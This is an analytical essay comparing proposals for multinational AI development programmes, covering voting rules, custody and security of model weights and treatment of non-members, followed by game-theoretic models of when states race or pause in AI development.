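The simplest plan is a petition from LAION, the German non-profit. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and any other willing country to fund a public supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 AI chips. The centre would publish its models and give researchers access to the training data. Elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it, but the petition has no rules for voting.

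In *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a €30–35 billion institution founded by European states and Canada. The *Blueprint for multinational AI development*, by Abecassis and colleagues, also leaves out the United States and promises members "collective governance" and "guaranteed AI access".

Two other plans put the United States in charge. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, partly modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought expects to be wrong about the specifics, but it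 gives exact numbers, so we can check how the plan would work.

| Proposed institution | Who may join | Is the United States inside? | How votes follow money | Who holds the weights | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facility (LAION, 2023) | Any willing country | Invited | No rule | Anyone who downloads them | Models and safety research |
| CERN for AI (2025) | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada; others in part | No | Partly by investment | The public, licensed firms or only the programme, depending on the danger | Models that are safe to release, and most research |
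| Multinational partnership (the Blueprint, 2025) | Middle powers | No | Collective governance; access may depend on contributions | Members run their own copies | Findings, among members |
| Allied partnership (2024) | US allies and companies | Yes, and it decides | Allies have no votes | American data centres, perhaps also licensed bodies in member countries | Perhaps edited safety assessments, to reassure rivals |
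| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | Yes, with 52% of the votes | In proportion to shares owned | The founders jointly, in encrypted parts | Weights only after a two-thirds vote |

### Whether the leading power belongs inside

The plans differ on American membership largely because they address different risks. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to stop depending on American suppliers. Forethought worries more about what one country might do if it alone controlled AI far more capable than people. It would accept a large American role in return for some restraint.

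American membership would bring chips, experienced developers and probably a better model. Belfield ranks an allied project against a purely American one and private companies on seven criteria. In his own judgement, the allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. He doesn't rank a project without the United States, but calls it "very much a second-best alternative" for the allies.

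Joining a project led by the United States might change very little for a country that fears being cut off. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them. An order like the one that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June 2026 could then also stop them from using the shared model.

Forethought tries to prevent this by placing half of the computing power outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. An ally could use a switch to stop the United States from seizing the project, but doing so would not give the ally a model to use.

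Forethought's treaty would also be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members won a larger say when they renegotiated, but the United States still wanted their cooperation then. If AGI could do the work of allied researchers and engineers, the United States would need those allies much less by the time talks began.

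### How votes follow money

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the shares. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Countries that follow the project's rules would receive 10%, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The voting requirement looks demanding, because the United States and all the other founders together have only 67% of the votes.

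Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, however. Suppose they bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the project counted only shares that carry a vote:

American share of the votes = 52 ÷ (100 − 22) = two-thirds

The United States could then meet the first condition alone. If the 10% set aside for rule-following countries carried no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12 points. The founders' separate vote would be the only remaining check, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves it out. An ally negotiating this treaty should probably care more about restoring that vote than about buying another 1% of the shares.

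Petropoulos and colleagues propose that each country appoint one representative and that votes depend partly on investment, with the members deciding the exact formula. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a representative of the European Commission might break ties. Expansion and other strategic changes would need supermajorities among both the founders and all full members.

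They would also have an executive director, rather than politicians, run the institution day to day, because governments that controlled project funding might favour their own industries, as France and Germany did with the Symphonie satellites.

Belfield considered consensus, one vote per country, and a mix of equal and weighted votes like that of the International Monetary Fund. He thinks the United States would reject all of them because each could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. Allies would instead be able to complain or leave, which he calls "voice" and "exit".

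### Why pay for something free?

Under LAION's plan, a country that contributes nothing would get the same models on the same day as one that pays for a fifth of the chips. This would suit a country such as Malawi, but it would be hard to justify to the finance minister of a country such as Germany.

We can write the minister's choice as two conditions. A country that considers only its own gain will:

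join a closed programme if B + X > c

join an open programme if p × B + X > c

Here B is the value of the models to the country, c is its contribution, X is the value of anything else that only members get, and p is the chance that the programme would fail without this country's money.

Take a country that pays 1% of the Centre's €35 billion, or about €117 million a year. Suppose the models are worth €300 million a year to it, and its absence would have a 2% chance of causing the programme to fail. If only members get the models, their value to the country easily exceeds its contribution. If the programme publishes them, the country expects to lose only €6 million a year by staying out, so the other benefits of membership would have to be worth at least €111 million a year to justify joining.

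CERN publishes its results and still has paying members because they get contracts, training and time on a machine they couldn't build alone. An AI programme that published its weights would be giving away the product itself, but it could still offer members computing time, jobs and influence over which languages to support. Governments also sometimes pay for things that benefit everyone, as Switzerland did with Apertus, though Apertus cost far less than a frontier programme would.

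Open release also gives attackers the weights. Schuhmann and colleagues propose special laboratories for high-risk work, with security levels like those of biology laboratories. They want these laboratories to share their safety research with the public, but give no rule for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Licensing, central access and open release

The Centre for Future Generations would decide how to release each model based on how dangerous it is. At first the programme would publish the weights. Once models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would help fund the research in return. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access to the models on its own servers.

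This protects outsiders from misuse, but it takes control away from members just as the models become more important. A government could run an early model on its own machines. Later it might have to rely on a licensed company, and eventually it would send its requests to a central service, as Anthropic's customers do now. The government would have a vote in the institution that owned the service, which is better than depending on a foreign company, but the host country could still cut off its access.

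Licensing fits the Blueprint's aims best. Central access would stop members from running their own copies, while open release would let other countries use the models without paying. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* mentions licensing as one way to share costs and benefits.

Belfield describes two ways an allied project could share its model. Users could access it through a central online interface, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. He compares the second option to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody passed the model on or trained it to do something dangerous. However, they could not detect a stolen copy the way they detect missing uranium, by weighing what remains, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

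Another compromise is to publish safety research and keep the methods for making models more capable secret. *CERN for AI*, the Centre's earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, lists interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the work that could usually be open. Non-members could use such research to check models, but they would still have to buy them. The two kinds of research can also be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

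In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests that companies and countries pool their frontier work in one civilian project. The project would keep its best models and give the rest of the world distilled versions that were still useful. How much this reduced other countries' dependence would depend on whether they received weights or only access, and on how often the project updated the models.

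### Sharing custody of the weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could use them. This may not be technically feasible for a frontier model.

A standard way to do something similar is to split the decryption key. If any two holders should be able to recover it, the project could hide the key as the point where a straight line crosses an axis and give each holder a different point on the line. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and recover the key. A more complicated curve can require six points instead.

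With this arrangement, any four founders could keep the weights locked, and six allies could unlock them without the United States. The arrangement would protect the stored file well. But the chips have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy it. Some chips have protected areas that make this harder, though Brundage wrote that these areas were too small in practice for a frontier model.

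Joint custody also does little for a country that fears being cut off. Its part of the key lets it help block other members, but it cannot run the model alone. A complete copy at home would make it safer, but a custody scheme is supposed to prevent members from having one. As a compromise, a programme could keep its newest model in joint custody and give every member a full copy of the previous one. Members would then have a backup that was perhaps six months old, and anyone who stole a member's copy would not get the newest model.

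Spreading the data centres among members can also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Juijn and colleagues would therefore build no more than five campuses, with fast connections between them, so most members would not host one.

### The member with the weakest security

Juijn and colleagues use a five-level scale for the security of model weights from RAND, an American think tank. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs with about $1,000 to spend. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 might stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states, for which RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion.

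Juijn and colleagues want level 3 protection on RAND's security scale for access to the weights immediately, and level 3 or 4 for sensitive work in general. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3. Attackers with the budgets in RAND's scale can probably do more now that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have made some attacks much cheaper.

Every extra copy gives thieves another chance. If each of n members has a probability r of losing its copy in a year, and the risks are independent, then:

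chance that someone steals at least one copy = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If ten members each have an independent 2% risk of losing the model, the chance that at least one of them loses it is about 18%. If one member is careless and has a 20% risk, the chance rises to 33%. The other nine could spend heavily on security and the model could still be lost through the tenth.

Juijn and colleagues would give sensitive results only to governments that meet strict cybersecurity standards. This makes sense, but countries with badly protected networks would get the results last, even though they may need the best defensive tools most. The programme could pay to improve these countries' security first. Keeping their copy of the results in another member's data centre would be quicker, but they would then depend on that member.

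High security would also make the programme a less attractive place to work. Belfield describes government facilities where investigators examine the finances and family ties of staff, who then work in windowless rooms without their phones. Some of these facilities employ only citizens. Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring home leading researchers from American companies, and many of those researchers might refuse such conditions.

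Brundage proposes building secure chips and data centres before the members pool their most valuable methods. He also proposes testing whether the project could divide its secrets among teams, so that no one person could leak them all. But dividing secrets makes it harder for members to check what the project is doing, and he accepts that it may be impractical.

### Countries outside the programme

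Forethought proposes that non-members be offered cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, non-members would agree not to attack members, and not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

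The profit share would be small. Forethought would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. If every country outside the nine founders qualified, Malawi, with about 22 million people, would hold roughly 0.04%. On a profit of $100 billion, it would receive about $42 million, or just under $2 per person.

Malawi could also lose its current access to advanced chips. Forethought lists the right to buy chips as good as Nvidia's H100 among the benefits of membership, which implies that non-members could not buy them. At present a country without a frontier developer can often buy or rent such chips and run a Chinese, American or French model on them. Under this plan Malawi would have treaty rights against one very powerful supplier, but fewer alternatives to that supplier. The members would decide whether Malawi was following the rules, and they could change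 the rules without its vote.

The Centre's plan is less restrictive because the institution would not have a monopoly. Partial members would pay less, and could use cloud services and take part in non-sensitive research. Only full members would vote or see the most sensitive work. Universities and companies in non-member countries could also join some projects.

Poorer countries might bargain for better terms if they had something the programme needed. Belfield points to the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which countries can claim a share of the benefits from their genetic resources. Training data might play a similar role, but a programme that can already download most of the text it needs has little reason to pay for it. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power data would give poorer countries.

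### Restricting some capabilities and speeding up others

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks most plans for an international project, including his own earlier ones, restrict too much AI development. If only the project may train frontier models, nobody else can build helpful ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* sets out his alternative.

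The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute limit and aim to build AI that can either substantially automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. MacAskill is most worried about automating AI research, because he expects progress to become extremely fast once machines can do all of it. A developer with a small lead could then gain a decisive advantage over all others.

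Governments would meanwhile speed up the development of AI that helps people cope with rapid change. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy advice, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, promise to buy systems that reach a given standard, or have the project build them.

Non-members would get many advanced tools under this plan, so they would have less reason to race the project. Some tools would benefit members even if a rival used them. For example, an AI system could help a hostile government find a treaty that both sides prefer to conflict.

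The main difficulty is telling permitted models from prohibited ones. A model that can modernise a ministry's old software can probably also write code for training AI, as Claude already does at Anthropic. MacAskill replies that governments punish financial fraud without defining every form it can take. He also expects so few companies to exceed the compute limit that supervisors could work inside each one.

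That depends on the limit. Forethought's draft treaty sets it at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that to train. The project can change the limit as methods improve, but it would have to lower it at least tenfold to cover those models, and it would then have more companies to supervise.

MacAskill also warns that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work. If this were easy, the project could not safely publish even the weights of its permitted models. Non-members would then have to use those models through an interface that the project could switch off.

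### A country that pays 1% of the budget

Suppose that criminals are hacking hospitals in a small EU country that pays 1% of a joint programme's budget. The country urgently needs the programme's newest model to find and repair flaws in its software. The largest member is angry with it over an unrelated dispute and wants to refuse access.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the country has about 1% of the votes but no seat on the board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. If granting access counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can refuse it alone. If it counts as a major decision, the other members still need American votes to approve it, because they have at most 48%. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block any enforcement against itself.

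Six friendly founders could unlock the weights and run them outside the United States, but deploying the model without the required vote would break the treaty. As a member, the country can at least buy advanced chips, and it can run an open-weight model on them if it has prepared.

In Belfield's partnership, the country has no vote, though the United States would probably consult it. Whether its hospitals keep access depends on where the model runs. If they use it through an American interface, they can lose access the same day. If a licensed domestic agency has the weights, the hospitals can keep using the model while the two governments argue over the licence. But if the project copied the F-35 programme's tiers, a country that contributed 1% might still be waiting for the newest model.

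The country's only real remedy is to leave, which would cost the partnership 1% of its budget. The Netherlands could make a much stronger threat even if it contributed the same amount, because ASML's machines are so hard to replace.

CERN for AI gives the country the most protection on paper. With 33 founding members, and assuming that half of the votes are equal and half follow contributions, its share is:

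½ × (1 ÷ 33) + ½ × 1% ≈ 2%

A member that pays 20% of the budget would have about 11.5% of the votes, so it could not block a two-thirds decision without allies that held about another 22%. The request might not even reach the governments, because the executive director handles daily operations.

If the programme publishes the model, the country already has it. If the programme runs the model only on its own servers, the large member may host them and could order the programme to stop serving the hospitals, whatever the board decided. The Centre wants rules that let members suspend a government's votes or expel it for deliberate obstruction. The other members would risk losing a fifth of their budget if they used those rules here, over one small country's hospitals. The Centre would set up the institution as an EU body, so the country could also go to the EU's courts, but the attack would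 probably be over before they ruled.

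## How fear of the leader's advantage affects willingness to cooperate

The voting rules of a shared AI programme matter only if enough governments join it. A government that fears the leading power has a reason to join, but it may also want to keep good relations with that power. The leading power, in turn, fears helping other countries catch up.

### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published a classic account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If they respond in kind, everyone spends more and nobody gains, even if no state wanted to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It nearly disappears when a state can protect itself with something that is obviously only defensive,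 such as a fortress.

AI used for defence can also be used for attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid software, for example, can also find them in a neighbour's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same programme and disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

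The members of a shared programme may only want insurance against losing access to the leading power's AI, but officials in Washington or Beijing may see a new group of countries acquiring cyber weapons. Members could reassure them by admitting inspectors or by staying a few months behind the frontier. A programme that follows closely behind gives its members a backup without taking away the leader's advantage, so it is about as close to purely defensive as an AI programme can get. A programme that tries to overtake the leader can't offer the same reassurance.

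### Why states care who gains more

Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, argued in 1988 that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more, because the partner could use the advantage against it later. He expressed a state's view of a deal as:

value of the deal = V − k × (W − V)

Grieco models the value a state places on cooperation as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose sharing a training method would earn the leading power 5 in fees and goodwill and earn a follower 15. The leader should share only if k is below 0.5, because otherwise its concern about the gap of 10 cancels or outweighs its own gain of 5. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between rivals. k can also depend on the technology. The United States helped European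 physicists build an accelerator but restricted its help with commercial satellites, where it had more to lose.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. Imagine ten similar countries, two of which build a model together. The first gains 10, the second gains 16, and the other eight gain nothing. The first country has fallen 6 behind its partner but moved 10 ahead of each of the other eight, so it has moved ahead of the other nine by about 8 on average. If the two partners were the only countries in the world, the first would be 6 behind.

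The same year, Robert Powell argued that states worry about such gaps when their partner could plausibly use force to exploit them. Germany, for example, doesn't refuse joint projects with France out of fear that a richer France would invade. But if AI makes attacks cheap, gaps that governments now ignore could start to matter. The UK institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AI is starting to make cyberattacks cheap, and a government can attack a friendly country's network without sending soldiers.

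Concern about relative gains should therefore be a small obstacle to cooperation among countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, at least at first. It is a much larger obstacle between the United States and China, which compare themselves mainly with each other.

### Uniting against the leader or siding with it

In international relations, states balance when they form a coalition against a powerful state, and bandwagon when they side with it. Stephen Walt studied Middle Eastern alliances in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) and found that balancing was more common. He also argued that states balance against whichever country threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. Weak states are more likely to bandwagon, because they add little to a coalition and have the most to lose by angering a great power.

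Fear of American AI may not unite the middle powers, because some of them fear another country more. Poland may resent an order that cuts off its access to an American model, but Russia is closer and a greater threat, and Poland relies on American troops to deter it. Japan has a similar problem with China. For such countries, greater fear of a nearby rival is a reason to move closer to the United States, whatever they think of its AI policy.

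A leader that fears losing its advantage may also refuse to share technology with allies. Even if it trusts their intentions, it may doubt their ability to keep secrets from rivals.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI races, in which participants played the United States, China and large AI companies. The players usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players rarely cooperated without government intervention, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down.

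The game's facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy, because states that expect to survive losing have less reason to fight. These are the impressions of three people who were already worried about AI races. The United States and China were the only states in the game, so it also doesn't show whether middle powers would form a third bloc.

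### How much fear is enough

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows when fear of the leader would lead a government to join a shared programme. The government joins if:

q × P × V > c + s

Here q is the government's estimate of the chance that the leading power will cut the country off. P is the chance that the programme succeeds, and V is the value of having an alternative after a cut-off. The country's share of the cost is c, and s is the punishment it expects from the leading power for joining, such as tariffs or slower chip deliveries.

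Suppose P is 0.3, V is 100, and c and s are both 5. The government then joins if 30 × q exceeds 10, that is, if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is greater than one in three.

| Change from the starting values | Chance of a cut-off needed to join |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Expected punishment rises from 5 to 10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Halving the programme's chance of success discourages the government more than doubling the punishment. A leading power that wants to stop the programme might therefore achieve more by convincing members that the programme will fail than by threatening them. Advocates, likewise, need governments to believe that it can succeed. The cut-off of June 2026 gave governments a reason to raise q, but it did nothing to convince them that a shared programme would work.

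Free open-weight models raise the threshold, because V should include only what the programme adds to them. If a downloaded Chinese or American model already provides 60 of the 100, V falls to 40 and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.83. The formula also leaves out benefits that don't depend on a cut-off, such as jobs for researchers or better terms from American suppliers. Including these would lower the threshold.

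Fear of a cut-off and fear of punishment usually rise together, since a leader willing to cut a government off is probably willing to punish it too. Suppose the expected punishment is 20 × q instead of a fixed 5. With the other starting values, the government joins only if q is above 0.5. If the expected punishment is 25 × q, it never joins, however much it fears a cut-off. This is the simplest form of bandwagoning, in which greater fear makes the alternative more attractive but raises the expected punishment for joining it by almost as much.

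### How doubt about other members fulfils itself

A programme's chance of success also depends on how many countries join. Suppose there are ten possible members and each adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success, so that P is 0.4 if they all join. Each government puts the chance of a cut-off at 50%, and the other starting values stay the same. A government then gains 2 from membership for each country in the programme, counting itself, and membership costs it 10.

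A government that joins puts in 10 and gets back 20 if the other nine also join, but only 2 if it joins alone. It needs at least five partners to gain more than it puts in. All ten governments will therefore join if each expects the others to join, and all will stay out if each expects the others to stay out. Either expectation proves correct, even though the technology and the danger are the same in both cases.

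Even a little doubt can make governments leave one after another when some fear a cut-off more than others. Suppose the ten governments estimate q at 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.48, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90. With all ten in the programme, a government needs a q above 0.25 to stay, so the one at 0.24 leaves. With nine members, the threshold rises to 0.28, and the one at 0.27 leaves too. The threshold then passes 0.30, and the departures continue until no members are left.

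The others could have prevented this collapse by cutting the most reluctant country's share of the cost from 5 to 4.5. That country would have stayed, and so would everyone else. Founders can also write a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so that nobody pays for a programme that is too small to work. Such a threshold does less to protect a country that the leading power punishes for signing.

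### More racers and more information

Even if enough countries join, their programme might make the world more dangerous by adding another competitor. The best-known model of this danger, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams, each trying to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

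A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and the risk is zero if µ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a race with µ = 2 and maximum enmity.

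| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to see when cutting corners on safety could decide the race. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 0.1 gives 10%.

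More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weaker teams take the most risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. If capability matters much more than precautions and enmity is moderate (µ = 6 and e = 0.5), the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The best team always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck but allow only two states. How much a lead helps depends on what they call decisiveness, m:

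chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−m × lead</sup>)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and a state's lead is its score minus its rival's. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. States take more risks when m is high, because a small lead then raises their chance of winning by more.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects who wins. A state that learns it is far behind may give up and take full precautions, while a state that learns it is close may cut corners. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, m rises as luck matters less. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. They suggest that m is low in early research and rises as developers learn which methods work.

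Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### Whether rivals can trust each other to stop

A race may also depend on whether each side would prefer a mutual pause to winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, and then reject it. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each side does better by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

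Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the United States and China face a trust dilemma instead. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets only 2, and its rival gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice only for a state that expects its rival to race. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

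The low payoff for racing alone follows from the argument for racing, which is that superintelligence would let one state overpower all others. If that is true, a rival might attack to prevent it, losing control of the superintelligence would be catastrophic, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. But the result depends heavily on that payoff. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it saw at least a two-in-three chance that its rival would too.

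Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can lead a state to build a technology it considers dangerous. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own, although it knows this could end in human extinction.

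Katzke and Futerman propose inspections, so that each state can see whether the other has stopped. Inspections work best when outsiders can easily tell the forbidden activity from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman admit that this is not the case for AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which inspectors could find. They add that more efficient methods would make such a project harder to detect. Anthropic reported low computing requirements for most of its 2026 models, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

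*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states would choose to pause. In its model, pausing is completely safe, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Whether the states pause depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely.

Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

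- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Because losing is less bad in this case, a state needs less fear of disaster to accept a pause.

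A large lead creates a different problem. The leader's caution can tempt the follower to be reckless, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states behaved alike. It can pause and still be likely to win, but if the follower races while the leader waits, the follower's chance of winning rises from 5% to about 19%. The follower will keep racing unless C is above 3.9.

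### Pausing when progress is secret

These models treat a race as a single decision, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research.

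A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on two limits:

lower limit = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g) × α

When the risk is below the lower limit, the companies race. Above the upper limit, racing forever is no longer stable, but restraint, meaning keeping pace with safety research, is stable. Between the limits, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 90% of the maximum speed of AI development, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of risk.

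Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that hides its progress for a time L can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. If g is 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could reveal such progress earlier. But when the risk is high enough, restraint is stable no matter how long the progress stays hidden.

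The earlier warning about information comes from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams choose their precautions once and can use information only to judge whether they would gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so information also deters cheating. A government deciding how open its programme should be needs to know which of these situations it is in. Publishing test results helps when others have agreed to slow down, but could make things worse in the last months of a close race.

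### Whether a shared programme adds another racer

Most of these models have only two competitors, and the weaker one wants to win. None includes a coalition of countries that pool their money and vote on what to build.

| Model | Who competes | Does it include followers? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Yes, teams that differ in capability |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Only as the weaker of two rivals |
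| Katzke and Futerman | The United States and China | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Only as the weaker of two rivals |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | Only as the company that is behind |

The objection that a shared programme would add another racer relies mainly on the first model. In the earlier example with public capabilities, adding a third team raised the risk of disaster from 42% to 53%. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to leave less room for a pause, though they did not model this effect.

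The comparison changes if the members would otherwise have built their own frontier models. Three national programmes alongside the United States and China would make five teams, and merging the three into one would reduce the risk from 67% to 53%. But hardly any middle power could reach the frontier alone, so a shared programme that got there would in most cases add a team to the race.

By contrast, three models suggest that a programme that stays in third place adds little or no risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the second team, so a weaker third team does not affect them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends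 only on the most capable AI in the world.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, a follower can also have accidents, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Second, these models leave out misuse. If the follower publishes its weights, criminals can use them whether or not it wins the race.

Openness could also narrow the gap between the leading developers. If a shared programme published a method that helped the second-placed developer more than the first, it might halve the leader's advantage. In the public version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that would also halve the leader's safety level if the race were close enough that the leader was already cutting corners. Published safety methods don't have this effect unless they also make models more capable.

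### Less fear, or a say in the limits

Advocates can reply that a shared programme would lower the fear that drives the race. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how far that fear would have to fall. With µ = 2, going from two teams to three leaves the risk unchanged only if enmity falls from 1 to between 0.63 and 0.71, depending on what the teams know about each other.

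The most dangerous enmity is between the United States and China. A fallback model from an open international research programme would make Canada or Germany less afraid of the United States cutting off their access to AI, but it would not make China less afraid of the United States. It could even make China more afraid, if Chinese leaders expected the programme to share its best work with Washington.

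A shared programme might help more if it left several groups of countries with capable AI, because the winner of the race would then find it harder to dominate everyone else. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that would reduce the winner's advantage and therefore the fear of losing. For this to work, though, the programme's AI would have to be good enough to defend its members, and those members would have to persuade both superpowers that they would not simply join the winner.

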